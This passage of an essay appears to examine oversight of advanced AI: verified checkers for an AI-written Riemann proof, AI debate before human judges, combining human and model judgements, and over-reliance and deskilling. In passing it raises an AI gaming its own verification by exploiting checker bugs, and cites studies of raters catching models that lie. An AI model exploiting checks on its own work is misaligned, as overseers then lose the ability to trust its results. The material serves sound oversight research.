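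*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a newer checker, con-leche, which has a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not bugs in the software that turns its code into a running program. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language to guard against those bugs. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision, which would be a concern if con-leche were the only check on Claude's mathematics, but people wrote some of the other checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

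### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

When the communities certified the proof, nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

Many mathematicians think the point of mathematics is understanding. In September, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. In the past, a solution to such a problem was a sure sign of new ideas,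 which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a large number of verified answers could damage this process, because AI's ideas would become part of mathematics only if people developed them.

Failed attempts can teach people a lot too. At about 11, the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by looking at the gaps between cubes:

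| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| Gaps between those | 6, 6 |

He found that fourth powers end in a row of 24s, fifth powers in a row of 120s, and nth powers in a row of n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). This never led to a proof, but it helped him understand polynomials better years later. A child who could ask a machine for the answer might not have bothered to look for the pattern.

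In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes mathematicians as falling along a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists more sharply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and compares the medallists' loss to that of navigators whose skill at finding longitude became obsolete. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but the Riemann proof gives him a good example.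 According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Those that relied on no other unproven assumption became theorems as soon as the hypothesis was proved, before anyone understood why it was true.

The medallists' best example is the Navier–Stokes problem, whose answer has little practical use. Eight days before the declaration, Tao (2026) pointed out that settling it would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers already know well what their simulations can do. Most of the problem's value lay in the new mathematics that a solution would require. A certificate provides none of that mathematics unless somebody can extract the ideas from the code.

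So Nguyen is right about results that other people want to use, and the medallists are right about problems studied for their methods. Whether people extract those methods depends partly on whether they get credit for it. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, holds that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and criticises OpenAI for neglecting that duty. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to reward good explanations as they have rewarded new proofs. In his response to the medallists, M. Levent Doğan adds that it is strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently when universities and journals spent decades rewarding it.

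### Getting the ideas out

People began trying to explain the Riemann proof almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and three main stages. The first shows that a certain sum over the primes never exceeds a limit in certain very long ranges. The second shows that a zero with real part above ½ would push the sum past that limit, so there are no such zeros. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out non-trivial zeros with real part below ½. A zero with real part 0.4, for example, would have a mirror image with real part 0.6, which the second stage rules out.

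A reader can follow the last stage in a minute, but almost all of the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that is meant to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide still reduces the hardest part to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The computer has checked the whole proof, so the gaps are only in the explanation. Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler and plans to write it up properly.

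De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess has been. In chess, at least, people can still learn from the machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero learned chess only by playing itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that guided its choice of moves, and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind.

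All four players did better on the new positions. With such a small group and no comparison group, practice could explain some of the improvement. The study could also rely on AlphaZero for a strong answer to every position, an advantage that teachers of most subjects lack.

### Checking code and experiments

Outside mathematics, software is the field most like it. People usually check a program by running it on examples, but a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. A formal proof can cover every input at once. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, De Moura talks with Lorica (2026) about using such proofs to check AI-written code.

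As in mathematics, somebody has to state what the program should do. If a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this. A complete specification for a hospital's records system is much harder to write. And a proof that software calculates a drug dose by a certain formula doesn't show that the formula is safe.

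Experiments can check claims about the world without anyone following the reasoning behind them, as a biopsy can check a diagnosis. But each experiment tests only the cases it covers, and some take years or would harm the people involved.

### Debate before a human judge

When nobody can check a claim directly, two AI systems could argue over it in front of a person. A judge who couldn't find a flaw in a long argument may still recognise one when an opponent points to it. Suppose the argument is a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the two systems disagree about the result. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If their answers differ, the dispute is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. After ten such questions, a single step is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which the judge can check herself.

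Real arguments rarely divide this neatly, so researchers have tested debate on people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about passages that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without any help.

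In both experiments, debaters could quote the hidden passage, and judges could trust that the quotations were genuine. Debate therefore worked where judges had a limited way to check the arguments themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a harder subject, disputed factual claims about Covid-19. Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after hearing one AI adviser. All of these studies used models much weaker than today's, and an error rate of 12% or 16% is far higher than a proof checker's.

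The researchers could calculate those percentages only because they already knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answer to a question such as whether a treaty to slow down AI would make the world better by 2040. Since nobody can rerun history without the treaty, there would be no record of whether judges in such debates tend to be right.

Questions of value are harder still, because people disagree about what would count as a correct answer. Lean could confirm that if every being that can suffer deserves moral concern, and a certain AI system can suffer, then that system deserves moral concern. But people who reject the conclusion dispute one of the two premises, and the proof would assume both.

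## When a less accurate human judge still adds information

Most questions come with neither a proof nor time for a debate, so people have to combine the judgements they have. Suppose the doctor and the system each estimate the width of a tumour, and a surgeon needs a single number to plan an operation. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the system's typical error is 1 millimetre and the doctor's is 2. The surgeon could use the system's estimate alone or a weighted average of the two.

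The best mixture depends on the size of the two errors and on how closely they go together. Let σA be the size (standard deviation) of the machine's errors and σH the size of the human's. Let ρ be their error correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the human a weight of

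w = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

and gives the machine the rest. The human's weight is positive only if ρ is below σA/σH, which is 0.5 for the doctor and the system.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the doctor | Fall in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a doctor's errors are typically twice as large as the system's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, a surgeon can reduce the average squared error by about 9% by giving the doctor's estimate some weight alongside the system's. If the correlation is 0.5, the doctor's estimate adds nothing.

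The surgeon has to get the weight roughly right, though. If the correlation is 0.2 and the surgeon averages the two numbers, the error variance will be 45% higher than with the system alone. Any weight on the doctor above 29% makes the combined estimate less accurate than the system's own.

When the correlation is above 0.5, the best weight for the doctor's number is negative. At a correlation of 0.8 it is −33%, so if the doctor's number is 3 millimetres above the system's, the surgeon should use a number 1 millimetre below the system's. A very high number from the doctor then suggests that something has made both numbers too high, hers more than the system's. Hardly anyone knows a correlation well enough to rely on this.

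### Why difference matters as much as accuracy

If the surgeon starts with the system's number and gives the doctor's a small weight, w, the system's error counts for slightly less, which lowers the error variance by about 2wσA². The doctor's own error adds little, because its variance is multiplied by w², which is one ten-thousandth when the weight is 1%. The main increase comes from the error she shares with the system, which adds back about 2wρσAσH. Giving a small weight to a poor judge's opinion therefore adds very little variance if her errors are uncorrelated with the system's.

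A more accurate doctor can therefore be less useful. If a colleague's typical error is only 1.5 millimetres but their errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the system's, combining the two estimates reduces the error variance by less than 1%.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe each judge as averaging a set of equally informative clues. Suppose the system averages 40 clues and the doctor 10, which makes her typical error twice as large as the system's. If 4 of her clues are also among the system's, their errors have a correlation of 0.2. If all 10 are, the correlation is 0.5 and she adds nothing, because the system has already used everything she knows.

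Independent judges can be especially valuable when a disease is rare. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has the disease, and the doctor and the system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83%, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

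### What happened when researchers combined people and machines

Complementarity means that a human and a machine together outperform whichever of them does better alone. Outperforming the human alone is much easier, since a person can do that by copying a more accurate machine.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but 0.46 better than people alone when people were stronger.

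Two tasks from one of those experiments show the contrast. The participants came from the same pool and used the same kind of interface for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. The people who were bad at spotting fake reviews would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

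That analysis is dated, because most of the AI systems in it were simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this may reflect other differences between the studies. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

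In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. A disappointing result could therefore mean either that people had nothing to add or that they had something to add but used the AI badly. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by collecting human and machine answers independently and using a rule to choose between them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) did this with questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. On the 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of at least three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two answers used each side's stated confidence and was right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more correct answers than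 GPT-5-mini gave alone, and Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The rules missed nearly all of this possible gain because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence did not predict at all whether it was right. People could still help on those questions, since in one set of conversations they were better than the model at noticing social manipulation, though the model was better at noticing technical threats. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added more on the science questions.

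### Checking AI for safety problems

The largest test of this kind is Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October. It used 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them close to the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. The 416 human raters gave 35,613 judgements, and the researchers took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer. Without any AI help, people were right 62.5% of the time. Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. Together, the results looked like this:

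| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

An ideal selector that picked a right answer whenever the person or the model had one would score 78.0%, nearly 13 points more than the model alone. However, Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected several others because models already got nearly everything right. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks that are hard for models, and people would correct far fewer errors on typical ones.

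The selection rules captured almost none of the possible gain. Some chose the answer from whichever was more confident, the humans or the model, and others turned to the humans when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Shi and colleagues tested the rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Some combinations did gain, but a user would have needed to know in advance which ones would.

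Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping the raters. In one, raters saw the model's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

| Human accuracy | No help | Three answers (Sonnet) | Split tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
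| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters became much less useful as a check on the model. With the three suggested answers, the share of items on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so the ideal selector would score about 72% instead of 78%. On one dataset, when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of the three was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one. Splitting the tasks often left people little to do. In the largest dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts.

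Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed. But if the assisted raters had been less able, they should have done worse on every kind of item, and they did better than the unassisted raters, by 7.3 and 11.5 points, on the items the models got right. It is more likely that their answers had moved towards the model's.

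The earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues supports only part of this. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so seeing the model's answers didn't clearly make them worse at catching its mistakes. That test covered only the questions the model was least confident about, where people may be readier to disagree with it.

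### Knowing when to side with the human

Nobody can use the table of right and wrong answers while making a decision, because filling it in requires knowing the correct answers. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes this objection to complementarity as a guide to action. A record of past success can justify some confidence in a team, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor should trust herself or the system about the patient in front of her. The paper adds that the usual definition leaves out the size of the gain and the human time it takes.

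Siding with whoever is more confident can fail even when both sides are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a doctor is always 70% sure of her answer and is right 70% of the time. The system is 60% sure in half of the cases and 80% sure in the other half, and it is right at those rates.

| Per 100 cases | System right | Doctor right | The more confident one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 60% sure | 60 | 50 | 50 (doctor) |
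| System 80% sure | 80 | 90 | 80 (system) |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 65 |

The doctor happens to struggle with the same cases as the system, and struggles with them more. Following the more confident judge therefore gives a worse result than always following either one. Someone who had seen their joint record would instead follow the system when it was unsure and the doctor when the system was sure, and would be right 75% of the time.

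Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the least accurate judge in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to majority voting. A calibrated probability shows how often a judge is right in general, but combining judgements well also requires knowing how often she is right when the other judge disagrees.

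The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that such rules usually fail. They can work well when the judges' errors are independent, or when people have a record of how both judges answered the same questions and what the outcomes were. Even without either condition, the others can safely defer to a calibrated judge who is 100% certain, because she is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest making one side the default and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. The doctor could override the default if she noticed that the scan belonged to another patient. But people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so a hospital would still have to check how those overrides turn out.

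*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers teams that always keep any answer the human and the machine agree on. If the machine is more accurate than the human, such a team beats the machine only if the human's overrides are right more often than they are wrong. Checking this takes only a count of right and wrong overrides.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. In all three, the clinicians' first answers were slightly more accurate than the AI's.

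In one of the four failures, radiologists classified knee scans with help from a simulated AI system. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and the final decisions were right 77% of the time. The radiologists stuck to their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. They could barely tell when to overrule it. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, they kept their answer 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. The researchers describe such cases as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but here the AI hardly discouraged the radiologists when they were right.

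A new system has no joint record to learn from. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows her own accuracy and can compare her answers with the machine's, but has little evidence about how often the machine is right. Here the human is the default, and the question is whether she can use the machine's answer with a guarantee of doing better on average than she would alone. Let δ be the weakest link between the machine's answers and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the strongest link between the machine's errors and hers, both measured as covariances. For numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, a safe rule exists only if

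γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her estimates that is error)

If her errors and the machine's tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and any positive δ meets the condition. She can then adjust her estimate slightly towards the part of the machine's answer that her own answer doesn't predict. If γ is positive, the condition is harder to meet the more accurate she is. For example, if only a tenth of the variation in her estimates is error, γ has to be less than a tenth of δ.

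In the data Byun and Wilder examined, human errors correlated positively with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, at 0.22 for predictions of social science experiment results and 0.96 for ForecastBench questions. As in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, part of the 0.96 correlation probably comes from subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts. Telling the model to argue against the expected answer changed the correlation for the social science predictions to −0.34, and a cautious combination of human and model forecasts then had about 6% less squared error than the human forecasts alone. None of the other prompts made either correlation negative.

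### What happens to the human share as machines improve

Suppose the correlation between the doctor's errors and the system's stays at 0.2 while the system gets better at measuring tumours. When the system's typical error falls from 1 millimetre to 0.5, the best weight to give the doctor's measurement falls from 14% to about 1%, and it reaches zero when the system's error is 0.4 millimetres.

But the correlation may also change as the system uses more of the doctor's clues. Suppose six of her ten clues are in data the system could use, and the other four come only from examining the patient. The system now uses 40 of the 60 clues available to it, including four of the doctor's six, which gives her estimate a weight of 14%. If a later version uses all 60, her weight falls to 7%, and including her estimate reduces the error variance by about 3%. Her weight won't fall any further unless somebody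 gives the system the last four clues, which would reduce it to zero.

So the doctor's lasting contribution is what she knows that the system doesn't. Her reading of a scan they both see adds information only until the system can extract everything from it that she does. If she can easily enter her observations into the system, the hospital may soon need her to observe the patient but not to estimate anything.

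These figures assume that somebody combines the estimates correctly. Amin and colleagues also study people who treat the machine's answer as independent of their own and so count shared clues twice. The table shows the best option when the knowledge everyone started with is worth as much as the person's own evidence. The machine's strength is its amount of information as a multiple of the person's.

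| Share of the machine's clues that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | strength below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

In the second row, a weak machine makes the person's judgements worse, even though its answers contain some new information, because she counts its agreement as new support for what she already thought. In every row, the machine alone eventually does best. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if machines improve and people don't learn to use them better. That conclusion depends on this double counting. In the same model, a person who combined her own judgement with the machine's answers perfectly would never do worse than the machine, although her advantage could become too small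 to justify her time.

### Could a second model replace the human?

A hospital could get a second opinion from another company's model faster and more cheaply than from a doctor, but in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people gave better second opinions than another model did. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the humans' errors and a model's. An ideal selector choosing between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, while one choosing between the humans' answers and either model's would have scored at least 78.1%. However, the humans were almost as accurate as the models on these tasks.

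Suppose those correlations, which describe right and wrong answers, also held for the tumour measurements. By the weighting formula, a second model as accurate as the first would then reduce the error variance by 20%. A doctor as accurate as the first model would reduce it by about 30%, but one whose errors were twice as large would reduce it by only 1%. If the surgeon had already averaged the two models, the less accurate doctor would add nothing. So a second model can replace a much less accurate human, even though the human's mistakes are less like the first model's.

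The case for a second model weakens if models become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. This was more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, newer models will provide less of an independent check on one another.

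Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A weighted vote might do better, since a simple vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the best model's, but no weighting can correct a mistake that every model makes.

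A hospital can test whether a doctor or a second model gives the more useful second opinion by comparing their readings of old scans with known outcomes. The doctors must have made their readings before they saw any machine's answer. The hospital can run the second model at any time, but the doctors' readings are harder to replace, because a doctor who has seen the system's answer for a scan can no longer read that scan independently.

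## How reliance weakens independent judgement

A doctor who sees an AI system's answer before reading a scan may copy it. If she does so every day for years, she may become worse at reading scans unaided. If every doctor consults the same system, they may all miss the same cancers. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others, because people who copy an answer may still be able to work it out themselves, and a profession can share an error without anyone having lost a skill.

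### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Copying is hard to study when the advice is good, because following good advice is sensible. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments using advice that was nearly always wrong. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all the questions wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer.

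In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could ask for advice, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
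| 1 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5%), but they were much more confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

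If people had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share of right answers would not have fallen. So some of them must have abandoned a right answer, or never looked for one, because the AI offered a wrong one.

With money at stake, people in the fourth experiment were somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and gave more right answers. But answering only paid off if the answer had more than a 50% chance of being right. People with AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, so they lost about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent, and anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

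Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the tool was unreliable, but participants had little way of knowing that. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 often got the same questions right, apart from the hardest one, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust a chatbot about a film. The experiments are better evidence that people don't notice bad advice than that they were foolish to trust it. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

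### When half of the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random.

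In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. They consulted it on only slightly more than half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot, and it wasn't detectably lower among those who had received more wrong advice.

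Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over one part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator. They also concede that surrender can be rational, and their own figures support this. If the advice is right with probability p and people respond as they did here, their accuracy will be

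0.71p + 0.315(1 − p)

This is better than 45.8% whenever p is above about 36%. Even with half of the advice wrong, people with the chatbot did slightly better on average than people without it.

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and people still overrule 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. In 1,000 consultations they would overrule 10 of the 50 wrong answers and about 67 of the 950 right ones. A hospital that relied on them to catch the chatbot's mistakes would miss four out of five. This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that assisted raters corrected fewer of a model's errors.

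People don't always copy an AI's answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors, describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done better by copying it more. They presumably had diagnoses of their own to defend, unlike people asked about something on which they have no firm opinion.

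Even people who gain from AI can misjudge how much they know. Renstrom (2026) describes a study in which people answered 20 logic questions from a law school admissions test. Those who used AI scored three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their scores by four points on average.

### Do doctors get worse without the machine?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of these growths. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

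*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations from AI-free days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

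Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer growths, or busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could mean that those high rates were partly luck.

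The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. The data fit either a change in the patients or a decline in the doctors' performance that the AI only partly offset. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and add that AI may look good in trials partly because using it makes doctors worse on the days without it.

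Later studies haven't found the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
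|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed detectably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using it. But their result does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five points, almost as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and by then the group had, on average, more than a year of extra practice, which could have hidden a decline.

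*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea of a temporary effect. At one centre, half of the examination rooms had AI, so it was in routine use throughout, as in Poland. Over three years, the detection rate in the rooms without AI didn't decline. However, doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could also have hidden some harm.

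Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a "signal", the review's term for a claim that rests on one study or on designs open to confounding. That seems right. The finding is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Some doctors reply that a decline would not matter much. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, and they compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilots. In a colonoscopy, doctors might spend less effort watching for growths and more on showing the camera every fold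 of the bowel.

In their reply to the letter, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating, but mention that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Pilots need those skills when the autopilot fails, which suggests the argument's first condition, that the machine is available nearly all the time or the occasions without it are unimportant. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they used it in only about half of examinations. Across all examinations, with or without AI, the share in which they found growths fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 24.0% after. If lost skill caused that fall, patients were worse off overall.

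The machine must also really replace the lost skill. In colonoscopy, the AI can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor moves the camera. In another letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite evidence that doctors' eyes move over less of the image when AI is on, and warn that doctors who wait for its marks may miss growths the AI wasn't built to find. For the doctor with the lung scan, the equivalent would be losing the ability to notice that a scan belongs to another patient.

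Finally, somebody has to notice when the machine goes wrong. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in use in hospitals when independent researchers found that it performed poorly. It scored 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hospitals can detect such failures by checking predictions against outcomes, even if no doctor has kept the skill of making those predictions. But when outcomes take years to appear or never do, hospitals need people who can still judge the cases unaided.

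A calculator meets all of these conditions. It is nearly always at hand, it replaces long division entirely, and anyone can check it against another calculator. AI that reads scans may eventually meet them too, but a hospital has to establish that for each system and can't infer it from high average accuracy.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

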